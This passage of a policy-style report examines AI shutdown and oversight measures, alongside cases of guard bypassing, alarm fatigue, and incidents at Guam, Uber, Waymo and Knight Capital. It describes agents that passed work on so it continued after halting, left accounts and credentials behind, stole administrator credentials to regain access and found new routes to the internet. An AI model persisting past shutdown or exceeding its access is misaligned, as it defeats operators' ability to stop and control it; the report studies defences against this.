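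If a purchasing agent has asked a delivery company's agent to book a lorry, halting the purchasing agent doesn't stop the delivery agent. One remedy is to give the delivery agent a permission that expires after five minutes unless the purchasing agent renews it. If the delivery agent has passed part of the job to a third agent under the same arrangement, it may renew the third agent's permission just before its own expires. With n handovers and permissions that last L minutes, the last agent may continue for up to nL minutes after the first is halted, or 15 minutes for three handovers with five-minute permissions.

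A central register that renews every permission would cut that to five minutes, but a fault in the register would halt every agent.

The July incidents included cases of work that continued after the agent behind it had stopped. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that sent about 10% of the assignments on the message board while it was active. Agents that took its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. If this coordinator had been stopped, the others would have kept working.

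Files and accounts can outlast every agent in a run. One agent in AISI's test left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, and later agents found and used them. At OpenAI on 19 July, agents based on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in storage. They used it to regain administrator access.

Stopping an agent therefore includes cleaning up what it leaves behind. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts its agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. An operator can do this by itself on its own systems, but AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what its agent had left there.

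### Britain's advice on pulling the plug

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several such incidents. The advice is mainly for organisations that plan to give agents considerable autonomy. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC advises these organisations to be ready to "pull the plug" on their agents as soon as anyone detects or reports an incident.

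The NCSC warns that stopping the AI process may not be enough. Operators may also need to cut network access quickly and break the connection between the agents and the model. An agent's program repeatedly calls a model, often on another machine, so breaking that connection leaves any copy of the program that staff missed without a model to call. Cutting network access also blocks simple scripts that an agent has written and that no longer need the model. Neither measure reverses payments the agent has already made.

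Other parts of the advice would speed up detection and the decision to stop an agent. To detect problems sooner, operators should be able to analyse agents' actions in near real time. To decide faster, organisations should name people responsible for high-risk uses, and may want to begin experiments in office hours, when more staff are watching. Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx said that someone must be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting", according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*.

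The NCSC also wants each agent to have its own identity and short-lived credentials. An operator can then cut off one agent without affecting the rest. OpenAI's agents had shared one Artifactory credential, so revoking it would have affected every task that used it.

The advice calls for protected logs for confirmation, if possible ones that nobody can alter. It also encourages operators to make their agents' traffic easy for outsiders to trace, so that a victim can report a problem the operator has missed. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, but the two companies did not compare findings until 20 July, a week after the attack.

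Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice. In May, ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, issued earlier joint guidance with the NCSC and other agencies. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes that guidance's recommendation to put "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains". Reversibility also gives operators more time to decide whether to stop an agent, since they can undo its actions.

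### Robotaxis in a power cut

The safety of a stop depends on where the system comes to rest. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at darkened junctions or in traffic lanes, and the company eventually suspended its service.

Suspending Waymo's service did not clear the cars that were already in the road. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported after a public hearing in March 2026 that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

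Waymo programmes its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The company said its cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully on the day of the power failure. But Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that a car will occasionally ask for confirmation that it is making the safest choice. Waymo told a hearing that a surge in requests for remote help had slowed its responses.

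Stopping and asking for help is sensible for one self-driving car in doubt. But "if you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem," Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, said in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

Suppose 20 remote workers each need two minutes to help a stopped car. They can help ten cars a minute, which is plenty on a normal day, but if 1,000 cars stop at once, the last one in the queue waits 100 minutes. Cutting each check to one minute would still leave it waiting for 50. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote operators it has for its fleet, so the city could not do this calculation with real numbers.

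Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals, so a car that needed remote help as a backup might have had no connection to request it. As with detectors that share a fault, one event both increased the need for help and made it harder to get.

A better safe state would be a parking space or a clear stretch of kerb. To reach one, the car has to keep driving without remote help for a minute or two after its confidence drops. The last part of the journey must therefore be fail-operational, and the software must be able to leave a junction safely when the traffic lights are out. Waymo has since adjusted its driving software, trained the staff who answer its emergency hotline and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

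Before Waymo won approval for commercial service in August 2023, city officials had already recorded dozens of cases in which self-driving cars stopped unexpectedly and obstructed traffic. Those cases showed that a stopped car can be a hazard, but they would have been a poor guide to a blackout, because a support team that can rescue one car at a time may fail when hundreds need help at once. A hospital would have the same problem if 200 AI tools all referred uncertain cases to one duty engineer.

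### Slower, weaker, older or manual

An operator can often choose something between normal service and a complete halt. Each alternative needs preparation.

| Response | What continues | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | The same work, more slowly | Limits that staff can change at once, with exemptions for urgent uses | One harmful action is enough to cause the damage |
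| Reduced capability | Advice, or actions that a person approves | Permissions that staff can remove separately, and enough people to approve actions | Approvers fall behind, or the agent finds another route |
| Older version | Most of the automated work | A working copy, tested on current data | The older version has the same fault |
| Manual fallback | The most important work | Practised staff, up-to-date records and working equipment | People cannot keep up |

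Throttling an agent gives operators more time to decide whether to stop it. An agent that takes 600 actions an hour would take 300 during a 30-minute investigation, but only 30 if slowed to a tenth of its speed. That limits the damage from a fault that does a little harm with each action. Throttling would not help much against an agent that could wreck a generator with one command.

An operator can reduce an agent's capability by blocking its internet access or requiring approval before it acts. If an agent proposes 60 actions an hour and each takes two minutes to check, the operator needs two people checking full time. A second model can do some of this work. OpenAI tested its automatic reviewer on records from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The company calls these experiments preliminary, and a reviewing model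 may miss the same problems as the agent.

A partial restriction also depends on knowing how the system is doing harm. In early July, for example, OpenAI repaired Artifactory by removing the shared credential and blocking the routes that responders knew about, but agents found another flaw and reached the internet about two days after the rebuilt version came online. The people leading the response had not yet recognised the importance of the message board. When staff do not yet understand a fault, a complete halt is safer if the work can wait.

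Moving to an older version works best when a recent update caused the fault. Someone has to keep the old version installed or make sure the supplier still offers it, and check that it can read data created since the update. Moving back may not help if both versions learned the same harmful behaviour. OpenAI stopped the model behind most of the attack and also the models derived from it. Even a different supplier's model is not certain to behave better. In AISI's test, 17 of the 19 harmful actions came from Mythos 5, but the other two came from an OpenAI model.

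Staff can rarely do by hand everything an AI system did. Suppose a hospital's AI agent books 500 appointments a day and its four clerks can book 40 each. If the agent is stopped, the clerks can book only 160, so the hospital should decide in advance which patients come first. The clerks also need a recent copy of the calendar that they can open without the AI, and practice using it.

Staff can also use these responses in sequence. At the first alert, they could throttle the system or restrict it to giving advice while they investigate, then halt it fully once the backup is running. This sequence causes little disruption if the alarm is false, so staff can begin it before they are certain.

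An operator may accept a switch it would otherwise refuse if the response to each alarm costs less. The power company in the second section refused a full stop that tripped falsely twice a year and cost $400,000 each time. Suppose each false alarm instead moved the generator to an older controller, at a cost of $20,000 in lost efficiency. Two false alarms and the device's upkeep would then cost $140,000 a year, against an expected benefit of $450,000. If the older controller prevented the dangerous event as well as a full stop would, the switch would be worth installing as long as keeping that controller ready cost less than $310,000 a year.

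## How operators disable protections or hesitate to use them

An installed shutdown switch or access gate may still not protect anyone. Operators learn how often it is wrong and how much it slows them down, and some then disable it or wait too long to use it.

### Responding to an alarm and trusting its silence

Psychologists distinguish two habits that people form when an alarm works well. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is doing other work while it is silent. Earlier research had implied that false alarms weaken only compliance and that missed dangers weaken only reliance.

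Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students at the University of Illinois. Each student had two equally important tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place, and they watched a deliberately awkward gauge and pressed a key when its reading left the permitted range. The reading left that range on half of the 80 trials.

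One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both faulty alarms were right on 60% of trials. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

| Alarm | Average response time, all trials | Response time after a true alarm | Skill at telling failures from normal readings (d′, higher is better) |
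|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 seconds | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 seconds | 0.41 seconds | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 seconds | 1.69 seconds | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 0.88 seconds | 0.37 seconds | 2.61 |

False alarms damaged both habits. Students in that group responded slowly to true alarms, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also kept looking at the gauge while the alarm was silent, even though it caught every failure. They steered less accurately, with an average joystick error of 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect alarm or no alarm. Misses damaged only reliance. Students in the fourth group also steered worse than those two groups, with an error of 182, but they trusted their alarm at once when it sounded.

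In the third group, 40 of the 72 alarms were genuine, yet the students did worse than those with no alarm. The AI monitor in the second section had a far lower ratio, with one justified stop in 100. If an operator sets a low threshold to avoid missed stops, its staff may therefore respond late when a stop is justified.

The experiment was small, with about eight students in each group, and nobody could switch the alarm off, so it is evidence of distrust but not of bypassing. Dixon and colleagues point out that a false alarm is easier to notice than a miss, and that the third group had more interruptions. Distraction may have caused some of the damage.

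In an earlier experiment, *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured how often people respond to alarms. They gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% followed a rule of answering all alarms or none.

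Matching the share of alarms checked to the share that are real can be very expensive, even though it feels reasonable. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are real, checking an alarm costs $100, and ignoring a real one costs $10,000. Checking them all costs $10,000. Someone who checks a random quarter spends $2,500 on checks and ignores about 19 real alarms, for a total cost of about $190,000. If operators can't tell which alarms are real, the cheapest policy is always to check all of them or none, depending on the costs.

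Training can overcome the habit of ignoring unreliable alarms. In a flight simulator, twenty commercial pilots followed their procedures for cabin-pressure alarms whether the alarms were 60% or 80% reliable. In other laboratory work, people ignored far fewer alarms when they could check whether each one was valid, though a heavy workload affected this benefit. A duty engineer should therefore lose less trust in an AI monitor after each false alarm if it shows her the suspicious command and not just a red light.

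### Bypassed machine guards

Factory workers have long had protections that they can bypass with a screwdriver, typically a switch that stops the machine when a guard door opens. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) examined the problem for Germany's accident insurers, using one survey of opinion and another of actual machines.

The study's best-known figure comes from its opinion survey. The 940 respondents, about two-thirds of them safety inspectors or company safety specialists, estimated on average that nearly 37% of protective devices were bypassed all or some of the time. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) later presented this estimate as a finding about machines, although nobody had counted how many were bypassed. Company safety specialists, who probably knew their own plants best, put the share at just under a third.

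For the second survey, inspectors filled in a questionnaire whenever they found or were shown a bypassed device, collecting 202 cases. These cases don't measure how common bypassing is, but they are better evidence of how and why people do it. According to the full report from DGUV, the umbrella body of the German accident insurers, bypassing a device took 12 minutes on average. About three-quarters of the cases needed no special tool or key. In ten cases, the manufacturer had supplied the means of bypassing with the machine.

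In the opinion survey, 43% of the reasons given concerned time (working faster, pressure to perform or higher output). At the machines, workers also said the guard blocked their view of the work. They bypassed the guards on many machines because they had no safe way to do a necessary job with the guard active, as the next table shows. The same machine can appear in both rows.

| Work for which staff bypassed the device | Machines | No safe alternative | Safe alternative available |
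|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic production | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Setting up, programming, changing tools and similar work | 82 | 63 | 19 |

Some machines run only with an opaque door closed, so a worker who has to watch the cutting tool to align it must either bypass the door switch or leave the job undone. But workers also bypass protections when a safe method exists. Staff did so on 40 machines in automatic production, and most of those who bypassed a device for a special task never restored it for normal running.

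On a scale from 1 to 6, workers rated the danger from the bypass at 2.53 on average, while inspectors rated it at 4.23. Workers may have concluded from experience that the bypass was harmless, but a thousand safe openings of a guard door are very little evidence about an accident that happens once in 50,000 openings. Inspectors see injuries from many factories, so their estimate is probably better, though their job may also incline them to stress the danger.

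Neither survey lists mistaken stops among the main reasons workers bypassed guards. Most of these guards worked as designed, and workers bypassed them because the design got in the way, so a more accurate detector would not have helped.

### The altitude warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill about three miles short of the airport on Guam, a US island in the Pacific. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died. The airport's glideslope, a radio signal that guides aircraft down to the runway at the right angle, was out of service. The captain was tired, and he can be heard on the flight recording saying "really...sleepy" about 20 minutes before the crash.

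Guam's air traffic control had a computer that could compare an aircraft's radar position with the height of the ground and warn the controller if the aircraft was too low. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the system, had set it to ignore aircraft within 54 nautical miles of the radar because it produced too many nuisance warnings. That left it working only in a ring about a mile wide at the edge of its range. A simulation after the crash indicated that, without this setting, the system would have warned the controller about 64 seconds before impact.

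The National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), puts most of the blame on the crew. The captain did not properly prepare or carry out the approach, and his two colleagues did not check him effectively. The board listed the FAA's "intentional inhibition" of the warning and its failure to manage the system adequately as contributing causes.

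Accounts differ about who silenced the alarm. FlightGlobal wrote that controllers had turned off its sound because of nuisance alerts, whereas the NTSB said the FAA as an agency had disabled it. The FAA's own account of the crash, *Boeing 747-300*, gives "reliability concerns" as the reason. The difference matters because a supervisor can catch a controller who mutes an alarm, but here the organisation responsible for the alarm had deliberately disabled it.

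A warning might not have saved the aircraft, since the controller would have had to notice it and radio the crew in time. In the last seconds, a cockpit alarm called out "sink rate", meaning that the aircraft was descending too fast, and the first officer replied that the sink rate was okay. Still, a minute's notice would have given the crew a chance to avoid the crash. The FAA could have redrawn the area in which the system gave false warnings, but it switched off nearly all of the system, which removed the true warnings too.

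### Uber's one-second delay

Uber put a similar compromise into the software of its self-driving test cars. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash reconstructs what the software did.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It discarded its record of her earlier movements with each change, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 43 mph, and then delayed braking for one second.

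Uber had programmed this pause, which it called action suppression, because the software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and braking hard for them could cause a crash. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard or the safety driver time to take over. If a collision was no longer avoidable after the pause, the car sounded an alert and slowed only gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as it recognised the emergency, and the brakes had acted at once, it would have hit her at about 17 mph.

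Uber had also turned off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking to keep it from conflicting with the test system. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

That left the safety driver as the only backup, and she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers weakly and doing too little about their lapses in attention. Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two people to one. A pause that relies on a person to act within one second gives little protection even if they are attentive.

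Uber suspended its tests and resumed them in December 2018 with two people in each car. It removed the one-second pause, let the software brake hard even when that could only soften a collision, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It sold the self-driving business to Aurora, another developer, in a deal announced in 2020. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

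### Approving almost everything

AI coding agents create the same problem in office work. Many ask for permission before running a command or changing a file, which makes the user an access gate. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. The company warned of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

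The 93% approval rate does not prove that users were careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are harmful. A careful user who refuses those ten and another 60 that look doubtful would approve 93%. So would a careless user who refuses 70 at random, but about nine of the ten harmful requests would get through. An employer could tell the two apart by mixing in a few test requests that any attentive person should refuse but that do no harm if approved.

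Some users stop answering individual permission requests. In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of Claude Code in which new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. This resembles a factory worker leaving a guard switch bridged, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them had probably moved from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when needed, which can be a better use of their attention if the agent's mistakes are reversible.

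Reducing the number of permission requests addresses the cause of inattention more directly than telling people to concentrate. One way is to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed area where it can act freely because it cannot reach other files or networks. Anthropic said in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission requests by 84% in its own use. Another way is to let a classifier approve routine actions. In Anthropic's tests, one such classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

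All these figures come from a company that sells the product, and they cover programmers, who can often undo an agent's mistakes. A hospital clerk approving payments might read more carefully, or might know less about what to look for.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Hesitating to use a protection can do as much harm as bypassing it. Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market, described the failure in an October 2013 order.

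A technician had installed new trading software on seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained an old function. That function kept sending orders because it did not track whether they had already been filled. When the market opened at 9:30, the system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, its computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the program. Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and staff generally did not read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders.

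Once trading began, Knight's staff searched for the fault while the system was still running. They removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which spread the fault to those servers. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident. The agency did not describe anyone who understood what was happening and refused to stop the system, so the case is better evidence of a missing plan than of hesitation. Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

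Stopping would also have done harm. A broker that disconnects leaves customers' orders unfilled, may be stuck with half-finished trades, and has to explain itself to clients who can go elsewhere. These harms are certain and immediate, while the loss from continuing is still uncertain.

Knight's losses averaged about $10 million a minute. Suppose that in the first minutes its staff had seen a 10% chance that trading was out of control, that they needed five minutes to find out, and that a needless disconnection would have cost $3 million. The expected loss would have been $5 million from waiting (10% of $50 million) and $2.7 million from stopping at once (90% of $3 million), so under these assumptions the firm should have stopped trading before investigating.

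An employee may see it differently. If she stops the system, there is a 90% chance that she will have to justify a $3 million mistake. If she investigates for five minutes, she looks diligent, and any loss seems to be the program's fault. Nobody can point to the money she would have saved by acting sooner. An employer can correct this by promising not to punish employees who stop the system in good faith, or by setting a limit in advance at which they must stop it.

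OpenAI's 30-minute rule also helps by making pausing the default. But the time limit has to suit how fast the harm happens. At Knight's rate of loss, 30 minutes would have cost $300 million.

### Are false alarms really to blame?

The experiments suggest that false alarms make people slower to respond to warnings. Dixon's students all had the same tasks and pay, so differences in workload or management cannot explain why those with frequent false alarms responded more slowly. False alarms may also lead organisations to weaken protections. In the Guam and Uber cases, the organisation did so specifically to avoid false reactions.

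Even in the FAA and Uber cases, false alarms explain the motive for disabling a protection better than the decision to do so. Both had less drastic remedies available, and the NTSB also criticised how each managed its risks. A well-run organisation with the same nuisance warnings might have repaired the detector, or disabled it briefly with a replacement in place.

The main evidence for other causes comes from machine guards. DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, a follow-up survey published in 2024, collected answers from 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them safety specialists. They estimated that staff bypassed protections on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on the rest. This figure is not directly comparable with the 37% in the earlier survey, because that survey asked about devices in metalworking and the later one asked about machines in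 many industries.

The survey results strongly support the view that poor design leads to bypassing. When asked which tasks most often led to bypassing, 63.3% of respondents chose finding and clearing faults, and about half chose setting up or repairs. People need to see or reach into a machine for these tasks. Among respondents, 45.4% said that people bypassed movable guards often or constantly, but only 14.9% said so of devices such as light barriers, which stay out of the way until someone comes too close. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) also attributes most bypassing to guards that do not suit how people operate the machine.

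The evidence on supervision is less clear. Respondents estimated that staff bypassed protections on 33% of machines where a manager had knowingly tolerated a bypass, compared with 22.9% where managers had not. Tolerance may well encourage bypassing, but managers may also tolerate it because their machines cannot be set up with the guards on. The same people also answered both questions, so pessimistic respondents could have been more likely to report tolerance and to give high estimates of bypassing.

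When a worker bypasses a slow guard to meet a production target, it is hard to tell whether the target or the guard's design is the cause. Removing the target might end the bypassing, but so might a guard that doesn't slow the work. Inconvenience alone can be enough, since American drivers rejected the seat-belt interlock of the 1970s even though they had no production target to meet.

To measure how much false alarms contribute to bypassing, researchers would have to reduce them at some sites, leave workload and supervision unchanged, and compare bypass rates. None of these studies did that. An operator can still learn a good deal from when its own bypasses happen and how long they last. If the power company's engineers disable the AI controller's stop after a run of false trips, the detector needs improvement. If they disable it whenever they service the generator, they need a maintenance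 mode with its own protection. If they disable it once and nobody notices for six months, a better detector will not help until someone starts checking that the stop is enabled.

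## Overrides, tests and legal duties that affect acceptance

When staff bypass a gate because it stops them working, the operator can give them an authorised override, which can turn a lockout into a short delay. An operator that still hesitates may want the supplier to provide test results or promise compensation for false stops. Legislators can also make a device compulsory, as several were trying to do for AI at the end of 2026.

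### Breaking the glass

Hospitals call their emergency override "break-glass" access, after the pane that people smash to reach a fire alarm. Suppose an unconscious man arrives in an emergency department, and the records system will not open his psychiatric notes because the doctor on duty does not belong to his care team. A typical procedure works like this:

1. The system warns the doctor that the record is restricted and offers emergency access.
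2. She enters her password again and gives a reason, such as "unconscious patient".
3. The record opens at once, without anyone else's approval, usually for a limited time.
4. The system logs who opened the record, when and why, and may alert the privacy office.
5. A privacy officer later checks the reason, and the hospital can discipline the doctor if it was false.

A doctor can open the record on their word alone, and the later check deters misuse. This works for medical records because a doctor could lose their job and one improper look usually does limited harm. The same approach would be a poor way to guard a model that can help design a pathogen, because disciplining the user afterwards would not undo the damage.

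A hospital also needs a way to reach its records when the login system fails. It can keep the password for a spare account in a sealed envelope and change the password after each use. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, requires hospitals to have a procedure for reaching electronic records in an emergency but lets them design it.

The main danger is that exceptions become routine. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006), Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied a month of logs from a Norwegian hospital records system. About 43% of users had used exceptions to open records, nearly 300,000 times in total, and 54% of patients' records had been opened this way. Checking every case at five minutes each would take more than 150 people working full time, and the researchers concluded that nobody could realistically audit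 the log for misuse.

A more likely explanation for these figures than snooping is that the Norwegian staff's ordinary permissions did not match the way they worked, for instance when patients moved between wards. A high override rate is therefore a warning about the gate as well as its users. It also gives the operator a count of false rejections under real conditions, which operators usually lack.

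Reviewers can deter repeated misuse without reading every entry. If they check a random 5% of overrides, someone who misuses the procedure once has a 5% chance of being checked, while someone who misuses it 50 times has a 92% chance of being checked at least once. A strict limit on the number of overrides would be worse, because it would lock operators out again on the busiest day of the year.

An override can make an otherwise unacceptable gate worth having. The gate in the second section wrongly refuses 5% of ten emergency uses a year. Each wrongful refusal costs $2 million, so the expected cost is $1 million a year. If an override reversed nine in ten of those refusals, that cost would fall to $100,000. The gate's expected benefit is $450,000 a year and its routine refusals cost $1,000, so the operator would accept it as long as misuse of the override cost less than $349,000 a year.

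With a hosted AI model, the supplier controls the access gate, so a hospital cannot override it by itself in an emergency. The supplier could give verified hospitals emergency passes that relax a classifier for an hour and trigger a review the next day. An override that cancels a stop needs stronger protection, because an AI agent might use it. OpenAI's agents stole administrator credentials in July, so a password on the same network would be a weak safeguard. A physical key in the control room would be harder for an agent to obtain.

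### What a supplier can prove

In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against its risks. An operator can slow its own adoption by refusing to connect a system until the supplier has met agreed targets. Missed stops and false stops need separate targets, because a supplier can reduce either one by moving the threshold, which increases the other.

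The table below gives targets the power company might set for its generator's AI controller and the access gate around it. The sample sizes give 95% confidence if the tests are independent and resemble real use.

| Measure | Target | Evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed stops | Fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous events | 299 simulated events in a row without a miss |
| False stops | Fewer than 0.875 a year, the company's break-even point | 3.4 years of generator running without one |
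| False rejections in emergencies | Fewer than 1 in 20 | 59 realistic emergency logins in a row without one |
| Time to stop | Less than ten minutes | The slowest result in the drills, not the average |

The supplier can collect 3.4 generator-years of evidence on false stops in just over four months by connecting its monitor to ten generators. The monitor would be unable to stop them, and the supplier would record each time it would have done so. If one of those stops would have been false, the trial has to grow to about 5.4 generator-years to support the same claim. A trial run in a mild spring won't show how the monitor behaves in freezing weather, so the company should also run sensor data from past winters through the monitor.

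Stress tests should combine problems that are likely to occur together. A storm may damage a sensor, slow the network and keep half the staff at home on the same night. The company should also hire people to attack the device. One team would try to get dangerous commands past the monitor, and another would try to trigger a false stop, since an attacker could use the safety device to cause a blackout.

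Suppliers have an interest in passing their own tests, and outside auditors can have a similar interest if the supplier pays them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California's advisers suggested that state officials might assign auditors instead. An operator with enough buying power can use its contract to assign the auditor itself.

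### Stand-down drills and work without AI

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a stand-down drill, in which the organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer reach any system and has stopped all activity. The article argues that organisations should not give agents access to their systems until they are sure the agents will stop.

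An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. The model may reply that it has stopped while the harness still lets it act, so the people running the drill have to examine the accounts and machines to check whether it has.

Drills also need to include several agents at once, because testing one agent at a time can miss what a group does. A hospital could give its purchasing agents a dummy order that passes through several of them, then halt one without warning. Staff would check whether its old credentials still worked, search for jobs it had scheduled, and record the time of the last action by any agent it had passed work to. They would then restart the service and look for duplicate payments. Repeating the drill at night, with one engineer on duty, would test the staffing that the hospital relies on for much of the week.

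The matching test for people is to run the service without AI. A demanding version lasts 72 hours and uses whoever is on the rota rather than a chosen team of veterans. The operator records how long staff take to get the work under control, how many mistakes they make, and which urgent jobs they postpone. A tabletop exercise can't provide this data, but it may reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to switch the AI off.

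Dependence on AI control grows with time. In 2022, the automation company Yokogawa used AI to control a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. That is hardly long enough for the plant's workers to forget how to run the column, but after three years some of the newer ones might never have done it. A fallback test from the first month is therefore weak evidence that staff could take over in the third year, and the company running the plant needs to repeat the test as staff leave.

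Evidence from hospital records systems suggests that these drills are worthwhile. In a 2014 survey of about 50 large American healthcare organisations, Dean Sittig, Daniel Gonzalez and Hardeep Singh found that 96% had had an unplanned outage in the previous three years. For 70%, at least one outage had lasted more than eight hours, and three organisations reported injuries to patients. A ward can partly replace electronic records with paper, but an AI system that monitors 200 patients at once may be harder to replace.

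Practicing restarts can also change whether an operator accepts a switch. Suppose the power company's engineers learn from a yearly $30,000 drill to restart faster, cutting the cost of a false stop from $400,000 to $150,000. Two false stops, the drill and the usual upkeep would then cost $430,000 a year, slightly less than the $450,000 benefit, so the company would accept the switch it had refused.

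### Who pays for a false stop

Compensation from the supplier can also make the device acceptable to the company. The company can tolerate two false stops a year if each costs it less than $175,000. A supplier that paid slightly more than $225,000 for every false stop would bring the company's cost below that limit.

The supplier would expect to pay about $450,000 a year in compensation and would probably add that to its price, leaving the company no better off. Compensation is useful when it leads the supplier to improve the device. If the supplier could spend $100,000 a year on a better detector that cut false stops from two a year to one every two years, its compensation payments would fall by about $337,500, so it would make the improvement. False stops, upkeep and the better detector would then cost $400,000 a year in total, which is less than the benefit even if the company pays all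 of it through the price.

If the supplier repaid the company's whole loss from a false stop, the company would have little reason to restart quickly or maintain a backup. A fixed sum for each false stop avoids this, because the company keeps whatever it saves by reducing the loss. If the supplier pays for false stops but not for missed ones, it will be tempted to raise the threshold until the monitor almost never acts. A contract should therefore charge the supplier for both errors. The two sides also have to agree on how to classify a stop when nobody can tell whether the danger was real.

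Standard software contracts usually cap the supplier's liability and exclude liability for the customer's lost business, so the operator bears most of the cost of a false stop. A large hospital group may be able to negotiate, but a small clinic will probably have to accept the supplier's terms.

The law may help people injured by a failure more than it helps the operator. A revised EU directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software in products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, without requiring injured people to prove negligence. Under it, people can claim for injury and damage to their own property, but a power company cannot claim for electricity it could not sell. A patient harmed by a faulty stop might therefore recover money from the developer even though the hospital could not recover its lost income.

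Liability for missed stops makes operators take harm to outsiders into account, but it can also discourage suppliers from offering a device at all, as American gunmakers feared. Liability may do little to change the behaviour of a firm too small to pay damages, unless the law also requires that firm to buy insurance.

Governments could compensate operators for stops that officials order. The US Department of Agriculture pays poultry farmers for birds killed to contain avian influenza, partly to encourage them to report outbreaks early. A hospital might be more willing to report a malfunctioning AI system if it expected to be paid for the interrupted service. None of the American shutdown proposals described below is known to include such a scheme.

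### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives covers a company only if it passes three tests:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, or a system that incorporates one.
- It offers the technology to others, for example as an online service.
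- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. A hospital or power company that only uses a model would almost certainly fall outside them. The law would affect it as a customer, when its supplier received an order.

Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to be able to halt inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the technology down. The companies would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it.

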